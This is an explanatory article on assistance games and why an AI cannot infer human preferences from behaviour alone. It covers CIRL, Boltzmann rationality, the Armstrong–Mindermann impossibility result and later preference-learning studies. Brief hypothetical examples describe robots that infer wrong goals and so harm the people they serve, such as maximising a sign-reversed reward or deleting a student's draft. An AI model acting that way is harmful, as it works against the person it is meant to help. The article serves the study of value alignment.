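# Assistance games and the problem of inferring preferences from irrational behaviour

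## What an assistance game assumes about the person it helps

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it does not know. Both act in the same environment, and the machine's only aim is to get the person what she wants, which it must infer largely from what she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It was first known by the paper's title, usually shortened to CIRL, but is now called an assistance game.

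Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue an objective they write down, and the proposal responds to the difficulty of writing a good one. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind CIRL, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* for machines built instead on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

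That last principle causes a problem. An observer can infer preferences from behaviour only with some idea of how preferences lead to behaviour, and people procrastinate, forget and misjudge. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how they err. How much this matters for assistance games depends on what the games already assume about the person.

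### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

The vocabulary of assistance games comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act well from rewards. A state describes everything in the surroundings that matters at a given moment. An action moves the world from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Its value is the total reward expected from following it, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one.

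Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from a record of her behaviour. To do this, an IRL algorithm must assume something about how her behaviour relates to her rewards. The simplest assumption is that she acts optimally, but people rarely do, so many researchers instead assume Boltzmann rationality, under which she makes random errors but chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the probability of an action as proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action.

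If two actions are worth 1.02 and 1.00, the person is only 2% more likely to choose the better one than the worse one at β = 1, but about seven times as likely at β = 100. In this model, mistakes that lose more value are always rarer than those that lose less, so someone who makes the same serious mistake every day does not fit it.

### Who knows what

A robot could use IRL to infer a person's reward function and then adopt that function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this. First, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should not try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective to maximise the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is more fundamental. Standard IRL assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone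 to make it. The owner would teach more by showing the robot where the spare coffee is and what happens to a pot left on the heat. Standard IRL can't account for such lessons, because they would be wasted effort if nobody were learning.

CIRL treats the human as a second player. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a parameter θ that picks one reward function out of a family. The starting state and θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot cannot infer θ from its reward, because its policy may depend only on states and actions. Instead, it holds a belief about θ, a probability for each possible value, which changes as the human acts. Because the players share one reward, the human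 gains by making herself understood, and the game needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning.

This set-up assumes that one reward function describes what she wants, that it stays the same throughout, that it is among those the robot considers, and that she knows which one it is. Russell notes that the last assumption holds only "in the basic version", and others have relaxed some of the rest. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for instance, allows her preference to change from round to round, and even allows an adversary to choose it, though she still sees it each time before acting. None of these assumptions requires her to act sensibly on what she knows.

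### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

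The robot will learn nothing further, so by the paper's Theorem 2 it should take the average of θ under its belief and act as if that were the true value. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90 times the average, ninety staples are worth 90 times (1 − the average), and fifty of each are worth 50. The robot should therefore make ninety staples if the average is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if it is above 5/9, and fifty of each if it is in between.

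Suppose the human behaves like an expert working alone and chooses whatever is worth most to her immediately. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If a robot assumes this policy and sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees her make one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

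Now let θ be 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly better. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, puts this case in dollars:

| She makes | Worth now | The robot then makes | Worth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $45.08 |

The expert's choice is to make two staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 2 cents now, but the robot's output is worth $50.00 to her rather than $45.90, a gain of $4.10.

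If she makes two staples, the total will be 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the total will be 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 for any θ. The two are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for two paperclips gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each whenever θ is between those values, whereas the expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

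Even if the robot knows about her new habit, it has no reason to change its policy. It now infers an average θ of 0.5 from one of each and about 0.22 from two staples, so its best replies are still to make 50 of each and 90 staples, respectively. Each player's policy is the best reply to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. The example proves the paper's Theorem 3, that in some games the human's best reply to a robot that assumes she is an expert is to stop acting like one. The robot's ideal partner is a teacher, who weighs the reward from an action against what the robot will infer from it.

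### Teachers and experts in simulation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much teaching helps in a larger problem by simulating a robot moving around a grid. The reward at each spot depended on its distance from a few fixed points, 3 in one version and 10 in the other, and θ gave each point's weight. The human steered for the first half of each run, and then the robot steered itself using weights it had inferred with a standard IRL method.

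An algorithm played the human in two ways. As an expert, it tried to maximize reward. As a teacher, it balanced reward against keeping the features of its path close to those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the human's θ. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is, while the teacher visits both good areas.

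Each condition covered 500 randomly drawn rewards. With 3 features, the robot's regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 features, instructive demonstrations lowered regret from 16.1 to 4.3, although they lowered the error in the robot's estimate of the weights only slightly, from 15.3 to 13.3. Presumably many of the remaining errors were in weights that made little difference to where the robot should go.

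Hadfield-Menell also varied β, how rational the robot took its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects near-random behaviour learns almost nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour also does badly, because many different rewards predict the same path and the teacher can't show which one is hers. Full rationality was therefore the wrong assumption even for a teacher who computed her demonstrations. No people took part in these runs, so they did not test the paper's prediction that experienced users will come to demonstrate in this way.

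### Where rationality comes in

The formal definition of this game does not require the human to act even roughly according to θ, although Russell's slides describe her as someone who "acts roughly according to θ". Her policy can be any function of θ and of everything that has happened so far, so she could always make the item she likes less. Rationality is assumed only later, when someone looks for the best pair of policies or has the robot interpret an action.

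The best pair is the one with the highest expected reward, assuming the players can agree on everything before the human sees θ. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives a way to compute it. The method uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees whatever both players see, and who gives the robot an action and the human a rule for choosing an action based on θ. Since θ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator faces a planning problem for a single agent with a partly hidden state (a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP). This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two players with private information. The players can also ignore the history, since the current state and the robot's belief about θ contain all they need.

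The solution prescribes the human's behaviour as well as the robot's. She has to pick the best action at every step, keep track of what the robot believes, and stick to a code agreed in advance. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call rationality and prior coordination "nontrivial assumptions" where people are concerned, and solve a version in which the human's choices are noisier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players, as their method requires, "may not be feasible in reality", and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at an equilibrium.

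Agreement matters because more than one code can work. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a blue and a red button and a robot that fetches blue or red objects. It is natural to press the blue button for blue objects, but pressing it for red ones is just as stable if both players expect it. The office-supply game also has a backward code, in which the robot answers two staples with 90 paperclips and two paperclips with 90 staples. A human with θ = 0.9 then does best to make two staples, worth 0.2 now and 81 later, and the robot interprets them correctly. If she uses that code with a robot that takes staples to mean staples, she ends up with 92 staples, worth 9.2 to her, when 92 paperclips would have been worth 82.8. Hadfield-Menell proves in the thesis that some equilibria are worse than others for both players, and observes that one can install a policy in a robot but not in a person.

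A designer could settle for a robot that responds well to whatever the human does, rather than seek the best pair of policies. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the robot's best response to a fixed human policy. The designer still needs a source for that policy, because the robot cannot interpret the human's actions without it. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in each value of θ is proportional to its old belief multiplied by the probability, given by the human's policy, that she would have acted as she did if that were her θ. The meaning of an action therefore depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses.

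In the office-supply game the dependence is easy to compute. The robot sees two staples, and everything else follows from what it assumes about her:

| Policy the robot assumes | What two staples imply | Average θ | The robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acting alone | θ below 1/2 | 0.25 | 90 staples |
| Teacher | θ below 41/92 | 0.22 | 90 staples |
| One of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | θ below 1/3 | 0.17 | 90 staples |
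| Picks at random | nothing | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| Makes what she likes less | θ above 1/2 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips |

IRL is the special case in which the designer fills this gap by assuming the person is an expert, or is Boltzmann-rational, which means an expert with noise added. Hadfield-Menell points out that a machine with unlimited observations can learn how its surroundings work, but cannot learn the goal "without additional assumptions about the relationship between goals and behavior". The expert who wants staples and the contrary woman who wants paperclips make the same two staples, so the robot cannot tell which goal a person has however many times it watches.

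## Testing whether behaviour alone can reveal preferences

Seeing the same choice again teaches the robot nothing, and seeing many different choices is not enough to reveal what a person wants either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They assume an observer with full knowledge of how the person's surroundings work and of her policy, which is more than anyone could ever collect. This observer still cannot tell what she wants, and watching her longer would not help, because it can already predict everything she does.

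In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a problem he called the easy goal inference problem. The solver gets unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even with these advantages. To do better than a person, a robot must know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, but a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes the mistakes without showing which they are. Armstrong worked towards a proof in blog posts in 2017.

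### A planner for every reward

The proof models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what she wants. The planner, which includes all her biases and lapses, turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A planner-reward pair is compatible with her policy if it produces exactly that policy, and the observer has to pick the right pair from the compatible ones.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π (Theorem 1 in the version that appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference). They call the proof trivial. If the planner p ignores its input and always outputs π, then p(R) = π. Because this holds for every R, knowing π doesn't rule out any reward function.

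This planner describes someone who would act the same way whatever she wanted. This is an absurd account of human psychology, but an observer can't rule it out from her behaviour, because he only sees how she acts given the preferences she actually has.

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards, even if the person acts perfectly. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what she should do. This ambiguity is harmless because her order of preference stays the same. Doubt also remains when the observer has seen her in too few settings. If she makes two staples rather than two paperclips, θ is below 0.5, but it could be 0.1 or 0.45. A perfect maximiser offered three paperclips or two staples takes the paperclips only if θ is above 0.4, and enough offers like this would determine θ. They might not help when her rationality is also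 in doubt, because the planner that ignores its input also outputs whatever she does in the new settings.

### Two rewards and four planners

A small case shows what an observation can and cannot do. A person chooses between A and B, and she wants one of them. The observer thinks either equally likely and considers four planners:

| Planner | Prior probability | Her choice if she wants A | Her choice if she wants B |
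|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.7 | A | B |
| Anti-rational | 0.1 | B | A |
| Always A | 0.1 | A | A |
| Always B | 0.1 | B | B |

She chooses A, which leaves four of the eight planner-reward pairs. If she wants A, she is either rational or someone who always picks A. If she wants B, she is either anti-rational or someone who always picks A. If the observer thought all four planners equally likely before she chose, each reward still has a probability of 1/2.

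With the priors in the table, the probability that she wants A rises to (0.7 + 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. Her choice raises the probability only because the observer was already confident that she is rational. If the observer had given 0.7 to the anti-rational planner and 0.1 to the rational one, the same choice would have lowered the probability to 0.2.

In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the sum is undefined without those weights. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

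Observers can infer preferences well if they restrict the planners they consider. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred the tastes of simulated people who walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Evans and colleagues considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even then, one finding was only that the person either made very noisy choices or was naive about her own future temptations, so her behaviour narrowed down the combination of planner and reward without determining either.

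### The contrary office worker

In the paperclip-and-staple game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that guesses wrongly how a person chooses can leave her with a much smaller reward. Suppose the expert, who maximises her reward, has θ = 0.2, and the contrary woman, who minimises hers, has θ = 0.8. Both make two staples. A robot that takes both women for maximisers responds with 90 staples, which are worth 72 to the expert. They are worth only 18 to the contrary woman, who would have valued 90 paperclips at 72.

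The observer could instead tell the maximiser from the minimiser by offering a choice between one staple and two, since the maximiser would take two and the minimiser one. But this test relies on the game's assumption that neither item ever has negative value. Without that assumption, the observer must also consider a woman who dislikes both items, values a paperclip at −0.2 and a staple at −0.8, and always chooses what is worst for her. She would take two staples over one and match the maximiser in every other possible choice, even though ninety staples are worth −72 to her.

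Mindermann and Armstrong bound how much a robot could lose by guessing a person's preferences wrong, using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

To see why, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap D. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies. A robot whose policy falls short of the best by x under R therefore falls short by D − x under −R. These two shortfalls add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. For instance, suppose R is the number of paperclips the robot makes, which can range from 0 to 90, so D is 90. A cautious robot that makes 50 paperclips falls 40 short for someone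 who wants as many as possible, and 50 short for someone who wants as few as possible.

By Theorem 1, the person's policy is compatible with both R and −R, so the bound holds however well the robot knows her behaviour. However, the bound describes only the worst case and does not measure how often a robot would encounter that case.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

This would not be a problem if the observer had a neutral reason to prefer one compatible pair to another. Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of data, and they usually favour the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem here.

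They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program must contain more or less the whole record. An observer with a simplicity prior gives shorter explanations a higher probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

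Consider a woman who would like to file her tax return early but does it on the last night every year. Here are five compatible pairs, of which the last three are degenerate:

| Her planner | Her reward function | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, but puts off dull tasks | High for filing early | Help her start sooner |
| The same planner with its input reversed | The first reward function with its sign reversed | Make her later still |
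| Indifferent: outputs her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her filing on the last night |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do anything except what she would have done |

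The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a line or two of code to the policy. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares the available actions, and its reward function only checks whether an action is the one the policy picks.

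An explanation with the signs reversed can be just as short. Engineers often describe a task by a penalty to minimise rather than a reward to maximise, and either description can be equally brief. A search for short explanations could therefore return the woman's penalties labelled as her rewards, and a robot that maximised them would work against her.

Mindermann and Armstrong make this precise with four conversions. Three turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses its signs. They call a programming language reasonable if no conversion adds more than some small constant c to the complexity of a pair. In such a language, converting the simplest compatible pair gives a degenerate pair that is at most c more complex. Reversing the signs twice gives back the original pair, so a pair and its reverse differ in complexity by at most c.

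### What remains a conjecture

The degenerate pairs are only nearly the simplest, so an observer could still find the reasonable pair if it were slightly simpler than they are. With a prior that halves for each bit, a gap of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore also need the reasonable pair to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but do not prove it, and it appears as Conjecture 9 in the published paper.

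The main argument is that a reasonable pair contains information about mistakes. For any pair, one can compute how far the reward for each of the person's actions falls short of the best immediate reward available. This shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and constant for the anti-greedy pair. For a reasonable pair it varies between situations, reflecting long-term plans as well as procrastination, loss aversion and hundreds of other known biases. A program for the reasonable pair must be long enough to generate these shortfalls as well as the policy. If no short program can extract the shortfalls from the policy, the reasonable pair is more complex than the other three.

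That last condition is open to challenge. A person's brain might contain something like a set of wants and a planner that acts on them. The shortest program for her behaviour might then work by applying the planner to the wants. The degenerate pairs would have to include that program plus a little extra, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a simple route from the policy to the mistakes would undermine their theorem. One peer reviewer, in the reports that NeurIPS (2018) released on the paper, called the claim that no such route exists "a strong assumption that is not justified in the paper", but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response.

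The conjecture seems likely to be true, if only because nobody has found such a route. A short program built around a goal might also contain the wrong goal. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a robot to pursue on their behalf. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-reversed pair is still within c of the reasonable one, and which of them is shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the person.

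### Languages, running time and triviality

Complexity depends on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, the specially designed language is little help to the observer, because whoever designs it must already know which pair is right.

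Another suggestion is to penalise explanations that take long to run. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try two measures that combine a program's length with its running time. The indifferent planner passes both easily, because it never calls the reward function and runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner would normally be slower, because it runs the person's policy once for every available action. But both it and the anti-greedy planner pass if they have access to the reward function's source code. With a few extra lines, the planner can detect that this code merely checks an action against the policy, and then run the policy only once.

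The appendix also considers requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rule excludes all three degenerate pairs, because each has nearly all its complexity in either the planner or the reward function. But a combination of two of them can satisfy the rule, using the indifferent planner with zero reward in some situations and the greedy planner with its matching reward in the rest. This combination is no more credible than its parts, so banning the known degenerate pairs one by one is unlikely to be enough.

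Some readers find the result too obvious to matter. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' work and advised the authors to emphasise simplicity instead. Another complained that the paper involved no human subjects, and that existing methods perform well enough even though everyone knows rewards are ambiguous. The result is unsurprising, because with no restriction on planners the theorem could hardly have come out differently. The point about existing methods is fair for narrow tasks, and Mindermann and Armstrong agree that IRL can do well on many of them. Christiano thinks a simple model of error may be enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

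### How people manage it

People routinely infer what others want, even from failed attempts. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program with a similar ability, which infers goals from both successful and unsuccessful actions. The program assumes that the agent searches ahead to a limited extent, acts, and then plans again. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires an assumption about planning in addition to behaviour.

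People presumably rely on assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans often call their own and each other's behaviour irrational, and often agree about it. If behaviour alone cannot justify these judgements, people who agree must share some normative assumptions. These are premises about what people want or which actions are mistakes, and they cannot be learned from observation.

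A reader with the username Veedrac put the objection more sharply. Even if simplicity cannot separate two formulas that differ by a pair of minus signs, perhaps it can separate a real person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Many philosophers would dispute that, but the theorem does not depend on it, because behaviour would fail to identify preferences even if they were real states of the brain.

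Armstrong also explains why the right interpretation feels simple. Evolution equipped people to understand others by treating them as similar to themselves, which also helps predict what others will do. This shortcut is simple only for a creature that already has that ability. For example, Thor would be much harder to program than electromagnetism, even though "Thor is angry" sounds like a simpler explanation of a thunderstorm. By the same reasoning, an AI without human empathy could predict people perfectly and still find it simplest to conclude that they are fully rational and want everything they do.

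## Choosing what to assume about human error

The designer of an assistance game has to give the robot some assumption about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that IRL systems will need built-in normative assumptions however powerful they become, but they leave open which ones. Researchers have since tried several, and much of this work comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group that Russell founded.

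### Writing the human model down

The most direct choice is to specify how a person's preferences lead to actions and have the robot use that model to infer the preferences from what the person does. Russell holds that assistance games can be extended in this way to people who are not perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve the extended game.

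The earlier method, with its hypothetical coordinator, had to search through every rule the human might use to choose an action based on θ. If she has four possible actions and θ has four possible values, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules at every step. Malik and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the game, so at each step they already know how the robot would respond to each of her actions. They can then calculate the value Q of each action, taking the robot's response into account, and use these values to work out what she would choose. A rational human picks the action with the highest Q, but the calculation works equally well with any other known rule that turns these values into action probabilities, such as Boltzmann rationality.

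They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. When she considered what the robot would infer from her actions, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as though she were cooking alone, they did worse even if she was rational, succeeding about 70% of the time, and about 40% if she was not.

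The robot still needs to know the human's rule. The contrary office worker fits this framework, since she always picks the action with the lowest Q, but the method gives the robot no way to learn that this is her rule.

Some common errors don't fit the framework. Q adds up present and future rewards, so two actions with the same Q look identical even if one is pleasant now and the other is rewarded only after a year. A procrastinator favours the first, so to model her the designer needs a rule that depends on when the rewards arrive.

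Researchers have written such rules for many biases, including short-sightedness, risk aversion and mistaken beliefs about how the world works, but it is hard to pick the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A robot that explains all behaviour by a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. A longer list of biases would help, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that any such list depends on what psychologists have discovered so far.

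### Learning how a person plans

The natural alternative is to learn the planner from data. The theorem rules this out if the planner can be anything, so Shah and colleagues looked for weak assumptions that would make it possible.

Their first assumption is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because someone who minimises a reversed reward function also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that her reward function is already known for some tasks, so the robot can learn from those how she errs. In a 2020 interview with Shah, the podcast host Daniel Filan mentioned an experimental design from economics that could supply known rewards. If people want lottery tickets at all, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, because they double the chance of winning.

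The planner in the experiment was a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. Its inputs are a map and a reward for each square, and its output is a probability for each move. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduced someone's moves, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. They combined these steps in two algorithms, each with 8,000 demonstrations:

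- Algorithm 1 knows the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. It fits the network to those, freezes it, and infers the rewards behind the other 1,000.
- Algorithm 2 knows none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 extra simulated examples, and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards behind all 8,000 demonstrations. Then it adjusts the network and the rewards together.

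The demonstrators were programs moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One was optimal and one planned only a few steps ahead. Two overvalued immediate rewards: the naive one got stuck at small rewards on the way to large ones, while the sophisticated one took detours to avoid getting stuck. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

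To score an algorithm, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The last column below gives their averages, and the other two split those averages by whether the demonstrator was noisy:

| What the robot assumes | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same planner everywhere, nothing else | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
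| Demonstrator is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Some rewards known (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Demonstrator is optimal, exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The first row shows the theorem in practice. When the researchers trained the network and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for Algorithm 2. Judging the robot by its predictions would therefore have favoured the version that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

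Both learning algorithms beat both standard assumptions on average. However, when the demonstrators had no noise, assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning their biases. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because even a biased demonstrator reveals the most valuable square if it eventually reaches it. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding that square. Learning helped most with the noisy demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards. For these, Algorithm 1 scored almost 99%, while assuming Boltzmann rationality scored about 76%.

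The paper's abstract is more negative, describing the benefit of learning the planner as "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. The evidence is from the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. But the exact planner assumed an optimal demonstrator, which was correct in that test. It scored only 8.7% when the same demonstrator had Boltzmann noise, and over all twelve demonstrators it did worse than either learning algorithm. The results support the narrower claim that an exact planner with the right assumption beats a learned one. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that assumes noise, but the paper does not report one.

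Shah had lost some of his enthusiasm before the paper appeared. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he responded to the theorem by noting that people infer each other's goals all the time, so some simple set of assumptions is probably enough. One such assumption might be that people are close to optimal when the consequences of a choice are obvious, and less so as the task gets harder.

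He worried more about what a machine would do with the result. A reward function inferred from present behaviour is a poor guide to questions nobody has faced, such as whether someone who can copy himself as software should get a vote for each copy. By 2020 he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very advanced AI, as he told Filan. He had also warmed to Boltzmann rationality, although he conceded that it probably leads a robot to treat people's systematic mistakes as things they want.

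### Watching uncertain decisions

Another approach is to choose which behaviour to observe. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, accept that there is no general way to recover the preferences of someone who decides badly. They show that some decisions do allow it, and that it is easier when the person is deciding under uncertainty.

In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1 and represents the doctor's preferences. If the probability that the patient is having a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so treatment is better when q is greater than c. An observer who sees that the doctor starts treating at a probability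 of 10% can therefore infer that c is 0.1, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If every test were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then make the same decisions, whatever their value of c, and the observer would learn nothing about c. The observer needs cases where q is near the threshold. The number of decisions required is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the acceptable error in the estimate of c and p is the density of cases around the threshold. Halving either the error or the density of borderline cases doubles the number of decisions required.

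The doctor need not be optimal, and might, for instance, ignore part of the patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still learn c if the observer knows which set of rules she is choosing from and she picks the best rule in that set. The result also holds when the observer knows only a family of possible sets, provided the family meets a smoothness condition.

These guarantees hold for an imperfect decision maker, but only under demanding conditions. The decisions must be one-off choices between two options, and the observer must know how likely each option is to be correct given what the doctor sees. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. This normative assumption is reasonable for doctors, and it rules out someone who wants patients to die but often fails to bring that about.

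Mistaken beliefs remain a problem. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 thinks heart attacks are twice as likely as they are. She treats patients whose true risk is 10% because she believes it is 20%. The observer would infer that c is 0.1 and conclude that she worries more about missed heart attacks than she does. The observer can learn her threshold from borderline cases, but not how much of it comes from her preferences and how much from her beliefs.

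### Using more than behaviour

If behaviour doesn't distinguish between two explanations, the person's thought process might. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* illustrates this with a poker player, Alice, who is in the last round against Bob. Only one combination of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing confidently. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose to get into Bob's good graces. Her choice is to call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or to fold and give up the hand:

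| | Alice trusts her cards | Alice trusts Bob's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose | Folds | Calls |

A poker player who calls may want to win and expect to, or want to lose and expect to. Armstrong represents her as a short program that estimates her chance of winning from her cards and her opponent Bob's manner, and calls if the estimate is above 0.5. Changing "above" to "below" turns a player who wants to win into one who wants to lose. Someone who could read the program would apparently know which she wants.

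But this reading relies on how Armstrong labels the parts of the program. One part outputs a number based on how confident Bob seems, and Armstrong labels that number an estimate of how good Bob's cards are. If Alice considers Bob a skilled bluffer, the same number could mean that she expects his cards to be bad. She would then be folding in order to lose, even though the code is unchanged. The original label would be easier to defend if the number became more accurate each time Bob revealed his cards.

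Armstrong generalises the point in *Learning human preferences*. One can know an algorithm completely without knowing which parts are beliefs and which are preferences, and choosing the simplest labelling brings back the degenerate pairs. For instance, one could label almost the whole brain as the part that selects actions and leave "preferences" as a wire that passes information along.

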